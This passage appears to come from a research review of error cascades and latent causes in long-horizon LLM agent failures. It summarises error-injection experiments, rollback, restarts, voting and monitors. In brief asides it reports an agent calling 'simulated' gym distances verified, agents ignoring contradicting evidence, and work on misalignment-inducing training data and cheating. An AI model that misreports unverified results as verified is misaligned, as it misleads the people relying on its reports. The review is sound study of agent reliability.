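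Early onset is weaker evidence than it looks that errors cause later errors. Wang and colleagues recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the failure. If a run contains three unrelated errors at random points, the median position of the first is 0.21, so a figure of 0.18 is about what we would expect if errors never caused one another. In 34 of the 95 runs, the consequences of a second, independent error also reached the failure. First errors don't always come early, either. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues released, the median first error came at step 14, and the median run length was 23 steps.

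Wang and colleagues also looked for evidence that should have stopped the error. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the mistaken belief or action before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In 41 runs the agents never mentioned the evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent, for instance, noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. *CodeTracer* similarly found that agents often collect the right evidence and then fail to act on it.

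This is consistent with both views. On the network view, ignoring a contradiction leaves a false belief in place, which causes more errors. But a general habit of ignoring contradictions is also a good candidate for a latent cause. The 88% is also a poor guide to how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the study included only failures, and runs in which agents used the evidence may well have succeeded. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Among runs with a visible sign of error, agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successes and 37% of the failures.

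The labels in Wang and colleagues' study need particular caution because Claude did all the annotation and no human repeated it. People had already marked a decisive step in 88 of the runs, which allows a partial check. Claude chose the same step in 40, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. The two labels are defined differently, so an earlier step isn't necessarily a disagreement.

### What happens as tasks get longer

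Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, varied task length directly. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens tasks by adding subtasks in four settings, which are websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. In more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, the success rate usually stayed steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few subtasks on websites and later in databases and operating systems.

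If the chance of success at each subtask were fixed, as in the p^N baseline, the success rate would fall fastest at the start and then level off. Averaging over agents or tasks with different chances doesn't change that. A slow decline followed by a collapse therefore means that the later subtasks were harder or that the agent's error rate rose during the run. Accumulated errors could raise the error rate, but so could a long context, even if the agent had made no errors.

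HORIZON's labels can't show whether earlier errors caused later ones or both came from a shared cause. One of its seven failure categories is "history error accumulation", and a judge that chooses this label has already assumed that earlier errors caused later ones. The reliability figures were also measured on only 40 runs, where agreement was 0.61 between two experts and 0.84 between the language-model judge and one human.

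Vending-Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, has much longer runs. A model manages a simulated vending business, making simple decisions over more than 20 million tokens. Every model tested had "runs that derailed" after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. Current models are far more capable, so these runs are useful as examples of derailment but don't indicate how often it happens now.

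An early error may cause later ones. For example, an agent that misreads a delivery date may think its stock has arrived, fail to sell it, and then keep trying the same thing. But an agent that has lost track of the business could also misread dates and forget orders without either mistake causing the other. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by correcting the date in a copy of the run and checking whether the later errors still occur.

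## Experiments that insert errors into a model's history

Correcting the delivery date would mean editing a run's history and letting the model continue from the edited version. Most researchers have instead run injection experiments, which insert an error into the history and measure what follows.

### What an inserted error can show

Some runs are prone to errors from the start, so an early error in a log may not be the cause of later ones. When experimenters insert errors into randomly chosen runs, the choice doesn't depend on how error-prone each run is. If later errors are then more common in those runs than in runs left unchanged, the inserted errors caused the increase.

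The urn and the constant failure rates that match its records give different results when the first outcome is forced. The urn starts with 1 failure ball out of 10. Suppose an experimenter makes the first draw a failure in half of the runs and a success in the other half. The urn's second draw is then a failure with probability 2/11 after a forced failure and 1/11 after a forced success. With constant rates, the probability is 1/10 in both halves, because forcing the first outcome doesn't change any run's rate.

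The difference could be large. In Rahman and colleagues' software runs, 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong. If fixed differences between runs fully explained this, as in the illustration with Beta(0.080, 1.594), a step after an inserted error would be wrong only 4.8% of the time, the average over all runs.

An agent's next step depends only on the model's trained weights, the context, and the random choice of each word. A lapse that persists across steps must therefore have left a trace in the text or in the agent's environment, and an experimenter can edit both.

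### Wrong answers in a running sum

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On each turn it gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But by turn 15, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, answering without reasoning first, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts.

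A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. For example, if the last total was 57 when it should have been 55, and the next number is −20, then 37 counts as correct.

The team then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no wrong answers in the history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which shows the effect of a long context. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, although the history stayed the same length. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning.

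Larger models handled long contexts better. With an error-free history, three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. Their accuracy still dropped steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history increased.

The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models could think before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer to the earlier answers. The models seem to have bypassed the errors rather than corrected them. They could do this because the context still contained every word and its number. Gemma 3 models, which lack the training that reasoning models receive, still showed the effect when asked to think step by step.

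This is hard to reconcile with a strict latent-cause view, since the experimenters changed only the text and new errors became more common. But the history contained 99 examples of the same operation, and if many of those are wrong, the history leaves some doubt about what the operation is. An agent's history is rarely so repetitive. The difficulty of each step matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the same Qwen3 sizes with a written counter that only had to go up by one, and the counter remained reliable where the running sum had failed.

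In an appendix, Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by re-reading failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimated that 48% of the failures in ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based simulation), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (general questions that require tools) resembled self-conditioning. In these failures, according to the annotations, the agent kept repeating or building on its own mistakes. The team didn't re-run any of them, so the percentages have the same weakness as other counts from logs.

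### Wrong drafts on hard problems

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four mathematics contests, two sets of exam-style questions, one test of understanding code, and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. It used only problems that strong open models solved some of the time but not always. Each model attempted the problems with no draft, with one wrong draft and with two. The drafts came from the three open models that did best on the task, so a model might see its own mistake or another model's. The prompt told the model to check each draft step by step, give a verdict, and then write a solution.

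On the mathematics contests, one wrong draft typically lowered the open models' scores by 10 to 20 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B had the largest losses, around 35 to 40 points. The drafts' length is unlikely to be the main reason, because correct drafts generally raised scores.

The proprietary models' scores fell much less. Averaged over the four contests, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's score by 2.9 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 1.7 points. These averages cover only 60 problems, and the proprietary models did no other tasks. They also saw only drafts by weaker models, whose mistakes may have been easier for them to spot. The Gemini results should be read with extra caution because six of the twelve scores listed for Gemini 3 Pro match those of Gemini 2.5 Pro to two decimal places, which looks like a copying mistake.

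Some of the loss has a simple explanation. The prompt allowed the model to adopt a draft that it judged correct, so a model that misjudged the draft could just repeat the wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran another version, in which the prompt stated several times that the draft was incorrect. The Game of 24 results come from 653 puzzles, far more than any of the contests had:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Wrong draft with a warning |
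|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.3% | 56.9% | 62.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.3% | 41.6% | 74.4% |
| Nemotron-32B | 79.5% | 56.7% | 74.1% |
| Nemotron-7B | 75.4% | 46.0% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.5% | 43.4% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3% | 32.9% | 48.9% |

The warning removed between 28% and 89% of the drop, so misjudging the draft was a large part of the problem for some models. Cheng and colleagues emphasise that some of the drop remained. Results elsewhere were mixed. On one contest, GPT-OSS-120B scored 55% with an unlabelled wrong draft and 34% with the warning. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test, five of the six models did better with a wrong draft and a warning than with no draft, probably because the warning ruled out one of the options.

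In the Game of 24, the models also wrote solutions closer to a wrong draft when they had seen it than when they had not, even when the prompt included the warning. A solution can be drawn as a tree, with the four numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation at each fork. The distance between two solutions is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one tree into the other. The closeness shows that the models were not starting from scratch, but it isn't a fault in itself, since a good correction may change only one operation.

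Reasoning protected models from the running-sum errors but not fully from the drafts, probably because the tasks differed. Both studies tested Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference. In the running sum, the earlier answers were bare numbers that the model could ignore. Cheng and colleagues told the models to read the draft closely, and the draft contained a whole line of argument that a model could borrow from. Their problems were also hard enough that the models often failed without any draft, whereas each turn of the running sum was easy. An agent that has to build on its own earlier work is probably closer to the draft experiment, since it can't always go back to the original inputs and start again.

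### Errors in conversations and agents' runs

Later experiments in 2026 used newer models and more realistic histories. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit. They replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks graded only as right or wrong, the edit corrected 51% of the wrong answers but made 15% of the right ones wrong. All five models got better at writing function calls, but four got worse at writing code. Earlier replies evidently contain useful work as well as mistakes.

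A failed conversation may also succeed on a second attempt by luck. Li and colleagues tested for this in 40 Qwen3-14B conversations. They replaced one reply at a time, reran the conversation, and compared the results with reruns of the unedited version. Of 219 edits, 57 helped, 35 hurt and 127 made no difference. The average gain was 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, so luck did not explain all of the benefit. *CausalFlow* (2026) applies a similar method to agents. It changes single steps in failed runs and re-executes what follows, which turns a substantial fraction of those runs into successes. These successes are evidence of a cascade only to the extent that unedited reruns from the same step succeed less often.

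Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, inserted errors into tool calls. After an agent wrote its first call but before the tool ran, the software replaced one argument with a plausible wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London. Over 1,085 pairs of runs by seven older models, the share of runs that ended in an error rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. However, the scoring counted a run as wrong unless the agent eventually made the call with the right argument. The rise therefore mainly shows that agents often failed to correct the inserted error. It doesn't show that one type of failure led to another.

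In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, where it succeeded in 40.1% of the runs without an invalid action and 8.2% of the runs with at least one. They then copied unfinished runs at a quarter or half of their length and inserted one to three failed actions with their error messages, without changing the simulated house or the number of actions left. Other copies received neutral text of equal length.

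Inserting three failed actions lowered the success rate by 8.2 to 8.8 points, but inserting three neutral turns lowered it by 5.6 to 5.9. Across all the versions, the errors themselves accounted for 1.9 to 3.8 points of the drop, and this effect did not clearly grow with the number of errors. It is much smaller than the 32-point gap in ordinary runs. Harder tasks probably account for much of the rest of that gap. But real errors can also change the simulated house, which the inserted ones never did, and a bad run may contain many more than three errors.

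Removing errors seemed to help more. Deleting one failed action raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0. The second range comes only from runs with at least two failed actions, and every deletion also shortened the context, so Wang and colleagues can't attribute the whole gain to the missing errors.

### False beliefs about the world

An agent's error can survive in two places, the record of what it did and the world it acted on. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, varied the two separately. They used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email, and stopped an agent just after it had successfully changed something in an app's database. They then either kept the change or undid it. Independently, they either kept the message confirming the change or replaced it with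 an error message saying that no data had changed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from each version, 1,040 times in all, and completed the task this often:

| | Message of success | Message of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change present | 48.9% | 38.5% |
| Change missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |

A false message of success lowered the completion rate by 17 points compared with a true message of failure. A false message of failure lowered it by 10 points compared with a true message of success. The effect of a success message was therefore 27 points higher when the message was true than when it was false. This difference was clearly positive by the team's stricter statistical standard in six of the eight models it eventually tested.

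False beliefs also led to a specific further error. In 40 of the 65 tasks, the original change had added an entry to the database. After a false message of failure, Claude Sonnet 5 added the entry again in 51% of its continuations, compared with 4% after a true message of success. This causal arrow from a false belief to a duplicate action is about as clear as any the research offers between two failure types. A careful person would also reasonably try again after reading that nothing had changed, so the later error was a sensible response to bad information, as were the 81 turns of waiting for Alex Turner.

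Pakhomov and colleagues point out that the two messages differed in content as well as in truth, which is a weakness of the design. Only the failure message explicitly described what had happened to the data. Measuring the effect of truth alone would require messages with matching content.

### Whether the errors act through a hidden state

A latent cause could still plausibly explain these results. A language model learns by predicting text, and a text with many mistakes usually contains more later on, because the same careless author wrote all of it. A model that has just read twenty wrong sums may have inferred that their author is bad at arithmetic. The inserted errors would then change a hidden state, the model's estimate of the author, and that state would produce the later errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe their models as drifting towards "a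 personality that makes errors".

The urn shows what this would look like. Suppose the model starts by assuming that authors' error rates follow the Beta(1,9) distribution. After reading n answers, k of them wrong, its best estimate of the author's rate is

(1 + k) / (10 + n)

After 100 answers, the estimate is 0.9% if none were wrong and 19% if 20 were. This is also the urn's rule for the chance that the next draw is a failure. If the model then makes errors at the rate it has estimated, it behaves exactly like the urn. A model that assumes its author has a constant hidden error rate, and imitates that author, would therefore produce a real cascade. (The formula is an illustration, and does not come from any of these experiments.)

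This reply corresponds to the case in the combined equations where errors raise the hidden state, so accepting it means giving up the strict latent-cause view. The remaining dispute is over how errors lead to later errors. If they do so by changing the model's general estimate of the author, any visible error should make every other type more common. With direct links, each type of error would instead have its own typical consequences.

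The existing results are mixed. The running sum result fits the general estimate, because the next word's number is unrelated to the earlier mistakes and there is little to copy. The Game of 24 result fits direct links better, since the models reproduced parts of a particular draft. The duplicate database entries also fit direct links better. In ALFWorld, invalid actions are an obvious sign of a bad author, yet they lowered performance by only 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did.

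A second experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues also fits poorly with the author account. They took 319 saved runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a plan, and falsified the record so that the agent appeared to have entered the right one, while leaving the wrong value in the plan. A better-looking record should suggest a better author, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 went on to get fewer of the remaining entries right, 43.7% compared with 50.1%. Part of the drop came from the falsified entry, which the models had little reason to revisit. Most of it came from other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that. The test would be stronger if the models could have told from the original record that the value was wrong.

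If the model is estimating its own competence, a mistake in its own earlier turn should matter more than one in the user's message. *Pigeonholing* (2026) measured how often models solved each of a set of spatial puzzles, with and without an earlier error in the context, and correlated the two success rates. A low correlation means that the error changed which puzzles the model could solve. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation was 0.52 after its own error and 0.74 after a user's error, as the author account would predict. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlations were nearly the same (0.73 and 0.70).

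Li and colleagues looked for this state in Qwen3-14B's activations. Within the same conversation, edits that improved the result changed the model's later activations more than edits that made no difference. The team then kept the edited text but restored the original activations at one layer to see whether the improvement would disappear. On the task of describing tables in words, the results from two sets of conversations were somewhat similar, but those from the second set were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The activations changed along with the behaviour, but the study could not establish that the edits improved the result by changing the activations.

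### Copying a run and continuing it

A test of the hidden-state reply has to change the text and the state separately. None of these studies ran the whole test on an agent, but each part of it appears in at least one of them.

1. Stop a run at one step and save everything, including the context, files and databases, so that all copies start out identical.
2. Insert an error in one group of copies and neutral text of the same length in a control group. If the original run already contains an error, remove it in a third group. In every group, decide whether to change only the record or the world as well.
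3. Let the model continue from each copy, and have annotators label the later failures without knowing which group a copy belongs to.
4. Measure the suspected state right after the insertion, for instance with a direction in the activations like the one for task badness.
5. Repeat the experiment with the error still in the context, but use steering to hold the state at the control group's level.

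The inserted error should be one the model might really make at that point. An experimenter can find one by sampling the model's output there a few hundred times and picking out the mistakes. The last two steps require access to the model's activations, so researchers outside the large companies can do them only with open models.

| Later failures after the inserted error | Later failures with the state held fixed | Best explanation |
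|---|---|---|
| As common as in the control group | Not needed | A latent cause that errors don't affect |
| More common | As common as in the control group | The error acts through the measured state |
| More common | Still more common | A direct link, or a part of the state that the steering missed |

The middle result would support the author account only if the measured state represents the model's estimate of its author. Researchers could test this by raising that state in copies without an inserted error. If inserted errors cause failures through this state, the same failures should become more common in those copies too.

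How many copies would this take? Suppose a failure occurs in 20% of the control copies and 40% of the copies with an inserted error. The number needed in each group is

n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ = 0.4, p₂ = 0.2 and p is their average, 0.3. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. The formula gives 82 copies per group, each continued once. Testing ten failure types against one shared control group therefore takes 11 × 82 = 902 copies.

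Ten comparisons are more likely than one to produce a false result by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by ten, which raises the requirement to 139 copies per group, or 1,529 in all. The same copies can also show which of the other nine failure types became more common after each insertion. That makes 90 possible arrows, and correcting for all of them takes 192 copies per group, or about 2,100 in all. By the earlier rule of 70 runs per edge, an ordinary network of ten failure types would need 3,150 runs, and its edges would have no arrows.

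These figures assume large effects. Distinguishing a 30% success rate from 33%, about the size of the effect in ALFWorld, takes more than 3,700 copies per group. The copies also shouldn't all come from one run, because a link that exists at step 12 of one task may not exist anywhere else. Taking two copies per group from each of 41 starting points requires the same 82 copies per group and gives better evidence about agents in general.

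## Which repairs each view recommends

An engineer can rarely pay for 2,000 copied runs of a failing agent before deciding what to fix. Under the latent-cause view, the engineer should change the model or its state, while under the network view, they should stop the first error or keep it from leading to others.

### Changing the model

The simplest change is to switch to a better model. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p and the agent never recovers from an error. Sinha and colleagues show that the longest task the agent can finish half the time then has a length of

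H = ln(0.5) / ln(p) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

If errors at each step are independent, halving the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% doubles the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing without error, from about 69 to 138. Switching to another model does not help if the new model has the same weakness, for instance because its developer trained it on similar data.

Retraining gives a sharper test of the latent-cause view. In the one-factor model, lowering θ by one standard deviation lowers the score for each failure type by its loading. With the earlier loadings, skipped checks would fall by 0.8 standard deviations and guessed addresses by 0.7, even if the training examples contained only skipped checks. If guessed addresses stayed as common, training would have taught the agent to perform checks without changing a common cause. Researchers could test this by training an agent against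 one failure type and counting the others in long runs. The closest results so far come from work on persona features, in which changing one feature reduced misalignment in several domains, but only in short conversations.

Filtering the training data aims to prevent the weakness from forming. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that strongly activates the features behind misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. A developer who filtered by topic could therefore remove many harmless stories and keep the examples that cause misalignment. This result may not hold for the much larger datasets used in a model's initial training. Filtering those would also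 mean retraining the model from scratch, which makes it the most expensive repair.

Steering takes less compute than retraining, but it requires access to the model's activations and can replace one failure with another, as the largest dose did in the cheating experiment.

### Preventing errors and recovering from them

Wang and colleagues use a small model to compare runs with and without recovery. A run starts clean. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability q. A run with an uncorrected error becomes clean again with probability r or fails for good with probability b. With b = 0.05, the chance that a run has not failed after 100 steps is:

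| | No recovery (r = 0) | Recovery (r = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| q = 3% | 11% | 64% |
| q = 1.5% | 31% | 79% |

The first row uses Wang and colleagues' illustrative numbers, and the second applies their formula to half the error rate. With these numbers, a 25% chance of recovery at each step helps more than halving the error rate. But recovery helps much less if the agent often makes mistakes because of a lasting weakness. With q = 20% and the same chance of recovery, only 13% of runs would get through 100 steps, because each repaired run soon goes wrong again.

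Several controls aim to prevent errors or catch them early. A task contract fixes the goal, the limits and the evidence of success before the run starts. A provenance rule lets the agent store a fact only with its source. Other controls check the agent's beliefs against the environment or have an independent judge read the evidence the agent ignored. Claude, which annotated Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs, judged that a task contract could have detected and acted on the fault in 64 of them, a provenance rule in 36, belief checks in 41 and an independent judge in 70. Nobody re-ran the agents with these controls, so the number of faults each would have prevented may be much lower.

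A harness can also break the link between the first error and the next without correcting the first. Agents that wrongly believe a request has failed often send it again. An idempotency key is a label on each request that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark called LIMBO, in which putting a key on every write lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The agent may still hold the false belief, which can still do damage elsewhere, but the repeated request no longer produces a second payment.

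Outside checks fail when they share the agent's blind spots. Suppose the agent's own check misses 30% of errors. If a second check misses 30% independently, 9% of errors get past both. If the second check relies on the same outdated web page as the first and misses 90% of what the first one missed, 27% get past both. The outdated page is a common cause of both misses.

Some failures wouldn't be fixed by retraining the model or by removing errors from its context. For example, Wang and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter had crashed 26 of 58 failed runs of an agent system called Magentic-One. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

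### Removing errors from the context

Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns of their running-sum task in the context. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer as they shortened this window. The task suits this repair unusually well because each new total depends only on the last total and one number from the list.

Most long tasks need more memory than that. During training of the terminal agent in *T1* (2026), 98.3% of full summaries failed because their requested length did not match the context budget, leaving the agent with only a short fragment of its history. It repeated finished work, and its average run grew from 22 turns to 30. According to *When History Is Multimodal* (2026), discarding old history can help when that history keeps the agent from finding a new solution, but it also destroys evidence that the agent needs to combine with later findings.

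A more selective repair removes the errors and keeps the useful parts. Cheng and colleagues tested two versions on problems that came with a wrong draft. In one, the model revised the draft before using it. In the other, it first wrote a strategy without the draft's influence and then filtered the draft, keeping only the steps that seemed correct and useful. Averaged over six models, the scores were:

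| | No draft | Wrong draft | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics contest) | 59.2% | 43.3% | 59.3% | 57.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 54.8% | 33.1% | 36.0% | 54.4% |
| CRUXEval (understanding code) | 69.1% | 51.2% | 62.2% | 60.9% |

On average, filtering recovered nearly all of the loss on the first two tests and about half on the third. Results varied a lot between models, and GPT-OSS-20B scored 59% on the contest with no draft but 46% with a filtered one. Cheng and colleagues conclude that neither method fully solves the problem. Both methods also at least double the computation. Writing a new strategy is partly a second attempt at the task, so a fairer comparison would give the model without a draft the same amount of computation.

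Cheng and colleagues also retrained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged a draft wrong. When it was given a wrong draft, its score on the AIME 2024 contest rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% with no draft. On the other three contests it gained only 2 to 7 points, and it became worse at using correct drafts. This repair changes the weights, but it works by weakening a link between an earlier error and a later one. So an engineer who accepts the network view may still have good reason to retrain.

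*Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) trained the context management itself, for agents that search documents to answer hard questions. Every model tested gave correct answers more often, and the mix of failures changed. With Kimi, far fewer runs hit the step limit. One change to the context can therefore affect several failure types, so a broad improvement doesn't prove that the model's weights caused the failures.

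### Self-checks and votes

Asking the agent to check its own work is easy to set up, but it worked poorly in the running-sum task. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total before each new turn. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then fell more sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check.

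Taking a majority vote over many sampled answers also gave only a small gain. In theory, votes can do far better. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper from the software company Lyzr, consider five voters that each err 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.12%

This calculation fails when the voters' errors share a latent cause. Suppose that on 4% of steps, a shared weakness makes every voter give the same wrong answer, and that on the other 96%, each voter errs independently 1.04% of the time. Each voter still errs 5% of the time, but the majority is wrong on 4% of steps. Patel and colleagues justify independence partly by giving each sample a different random seed, but a new seed changes neither the weights nor the context. Mixing different models, which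 they also recommend, should help more, as long as the models have different weaknesses.

In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, one model produced all the votes from the same history. Any errors in that history could have affected every vote, so a poor result from voting doesn't show whether the shared cause is in the model or in the history.

### Restarts and rollbacks

A restart gives the agent an empty context and, if the harness also resets the environment, removes the effects of earlier actions. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) compares K fresh attempts with K attempts in one growing context. Let p₀ be the chance that a clean attempt succeeds and p₁ the chance for an attempt made after a failure in the same context. The chances of at least one success are

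fresh attempts: 1 − (1 − p₀)^K

same context: 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K − 1)

For the software benchmark SWE-bench, the paper uses p₀ = 0.761, p₁ = 0.113 and K = 3. This gives 98.6% for fresh attempts and 81.2% for retries in the same context, a ratio of 1.21. (The printed proof takes p₁ to be the larger of the two, which would reverse the result. The theorem holds when p₁ is smaller, as it is here.)

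The 98.6% figure assumes that the agent has the same chance of success on every task. If it always solves 76.1% of the tasks and never solves the rest, fresh attempts add nothing. A low p₁ could result from a contaminated context or from task difficulty, because the tasks that need a second attempt tend to be harder.

An engineer must also decide when to restart. Suppose an alarm goes off in a share A of runs, and a share c of those runs would have succeeded if left alone. If restarts succeed with probability R, then restarting after every alarm changes the success rate by

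A × (R − c)

In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) derive an equivalent result and show that an alarm with 90% accuracy can lower the success rate by 5 points or raise it by 35. These figures follow, for example, if half of all runs are heading for failure and the alarm goes off in 90% of those runs and 10% of the others. Then A is 50% and c is 10%, so the change is −5 points if restarts never succeed and +35 if they succeed 80% of the time.

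An error is often a bad reason to restart. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents solved the task in 72% of the software runs that contained an error. An alarm that went off at every error would have c = 0.72, and restarting would lower the success rate unless more than 72% of restarts succeeded. In computer use, only 19% of runs with an error succeeded, so restarting would raise the success rate if more than 19% of restarts succeeded.

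Jain and Vedam's own trial, on 19 issues from the SymPy software project, was discouraging. For one model, restarting after 16 of 30 calls appeared to add 2.29 points, but the whole gain came from one failed attempt at one task. For a second model, results were 42.29 points lower with restarting. Replacing the conversation with a short summary while keeping the agent's edits did not raise verified success either. None of their 103 comparisons between restarting and continuing met their standard of evidence, and the trial is too small to rule out modest benefits.

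A rollback returns the agent to an earlier step instead of the beginning. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the context and workspace files after every model output. An agent that considers itself stuck can choose one of these checkpoints and write a note on what it has learned. The system then restores the context and files and adds the note.

On 82 long engineering tasks, rollback had a higher success rate than three alternatives with both GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and its lead grew with the length of the run. Simply continuing solved 62.2% of the tasks with GPT-5.4 and 33.7% with GPT-5.4 mini, and it stopped improving earliest. Restarting with notes from earlier attempts solved more than continuing. With GPT-5.4, a safety reviewer that rejected risky actions did much worse than continuing, but with the smaller model it did about the same.

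These results are encouraging for the network view, since rollback and restart both remove errors and both beat continuing. But both repairs also give the agent new attempts, which would help if its errors were just bad luck. The trial had no limit on steps or tokens, and an outside checker named the first unmet requirement after every submission. Rollback may work less well when nothing tells the agent what is wrong. Zhuang and colleagues measured run length by how long the agent took when it continued without rollback or restart, so the longest runs were probably on the hardest tasks, where rollback had the most room to help.

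The agent must keep the note after the rollback, but the note must not reintroduce false beliefs. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) keeps the goal, general knowledge of the environment, earlier milestones and an analysis of the failure in the note. It leaves out the agent's current state, because a statement such as "the file is saved" becomes false once the harness removes the file. The method raised average success by up to 6.57 points over the methods it was compared with.

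*LongDS-Bench* (2026) reset the code environment once during long data analyses. Accuracy afterwards rose on tasks where agents had done badly without a reset and fell on tasks where they had done well. Resetting a run that is going well plausibly does harm, but some of this pattern would appear even if resets did nothing. Scores that were very low or very high partly through luck, such as 20% or 90%, tend to move back toward the average on any second run.

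The annotated failures suggest that rollback has limits. In 35 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs, restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough. In 56, the fault was in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. The remaining four had errors in shared state, which a local restore doesn't change. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by replanning or retrying, but never fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it.

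These judgments are based on finished logs and should be tested experimentally. For each of the 56 runs, an experimenter could restore the agent to the moment before it wrote its plan and sample 20 new plans. If nearly all of them contained the same fault, the cause would be the model or the task description, and rollback would not help without new information. If only a few did, rollback might work better than the annotation suggests.

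### Choosing among finished runs

Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout to read an agent's run and judge each step. They then used it to choose among several complete runs of the same task. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 50.1% to 53.2% on BixBench. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is seven or eight of 89 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger model, reached only 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 75.8% on SWE-bench Verified when it chose from the same runs.

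Choosing among runs can only help on tasks where some runs succeed and others fail. The gains are therefore evidence against an extreme latent-cause view, in which the model and the task determine every outcome before the first step. They aren't evidence for cascades in particular, because independent slips or a temporary lapse would also make some runs fail. The runs had already ended when Scout was used, so it didn't interrupt any chain of errors. Rahman and colleagues suggest using it to catch errors as they happen, which would be a better test of the network view.

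The method requires several runs per task, 16 for BixBench. It can't help if the same weakness spoils every run. It is also a poor fit for tasks that affect other people, since an agent can't send 16 versions of a message to a colleague and keep the best one.

### Matching the repair to the pattern

The table below is an inference from these results, and nobody has tested it as a guide.

| What happens | Explanation it favours | Repair to try first |
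|---|---|---|
| The errors vanish in most fresh runs of the task | A chain of errors or a temporary state | Roll back to before the first error and add a check there |
| They return after a restart, but only on this task | The task or the harness | Correct the instructions, tools or permissions |
| They return after a restart and recur across unrelated tasks | A latent cause in the model | Try another model, then consider retraining |
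| They stop when somebody corrects one error and keeps the rest of the run | A network | Block that error or its link to the next |
| They continue after that correction | A latent cause, or an error that remains in the environment | Inspect the environment, then change the model |

One restart isn't enough to establish a pattern, because an agent that fails 60% of the time for a fixed reason will still succeed on 40% of fresh attempts. It would succeed three times in a row only 6.4% of the time, so three successes begin to suggest that something went wrong within the original run.

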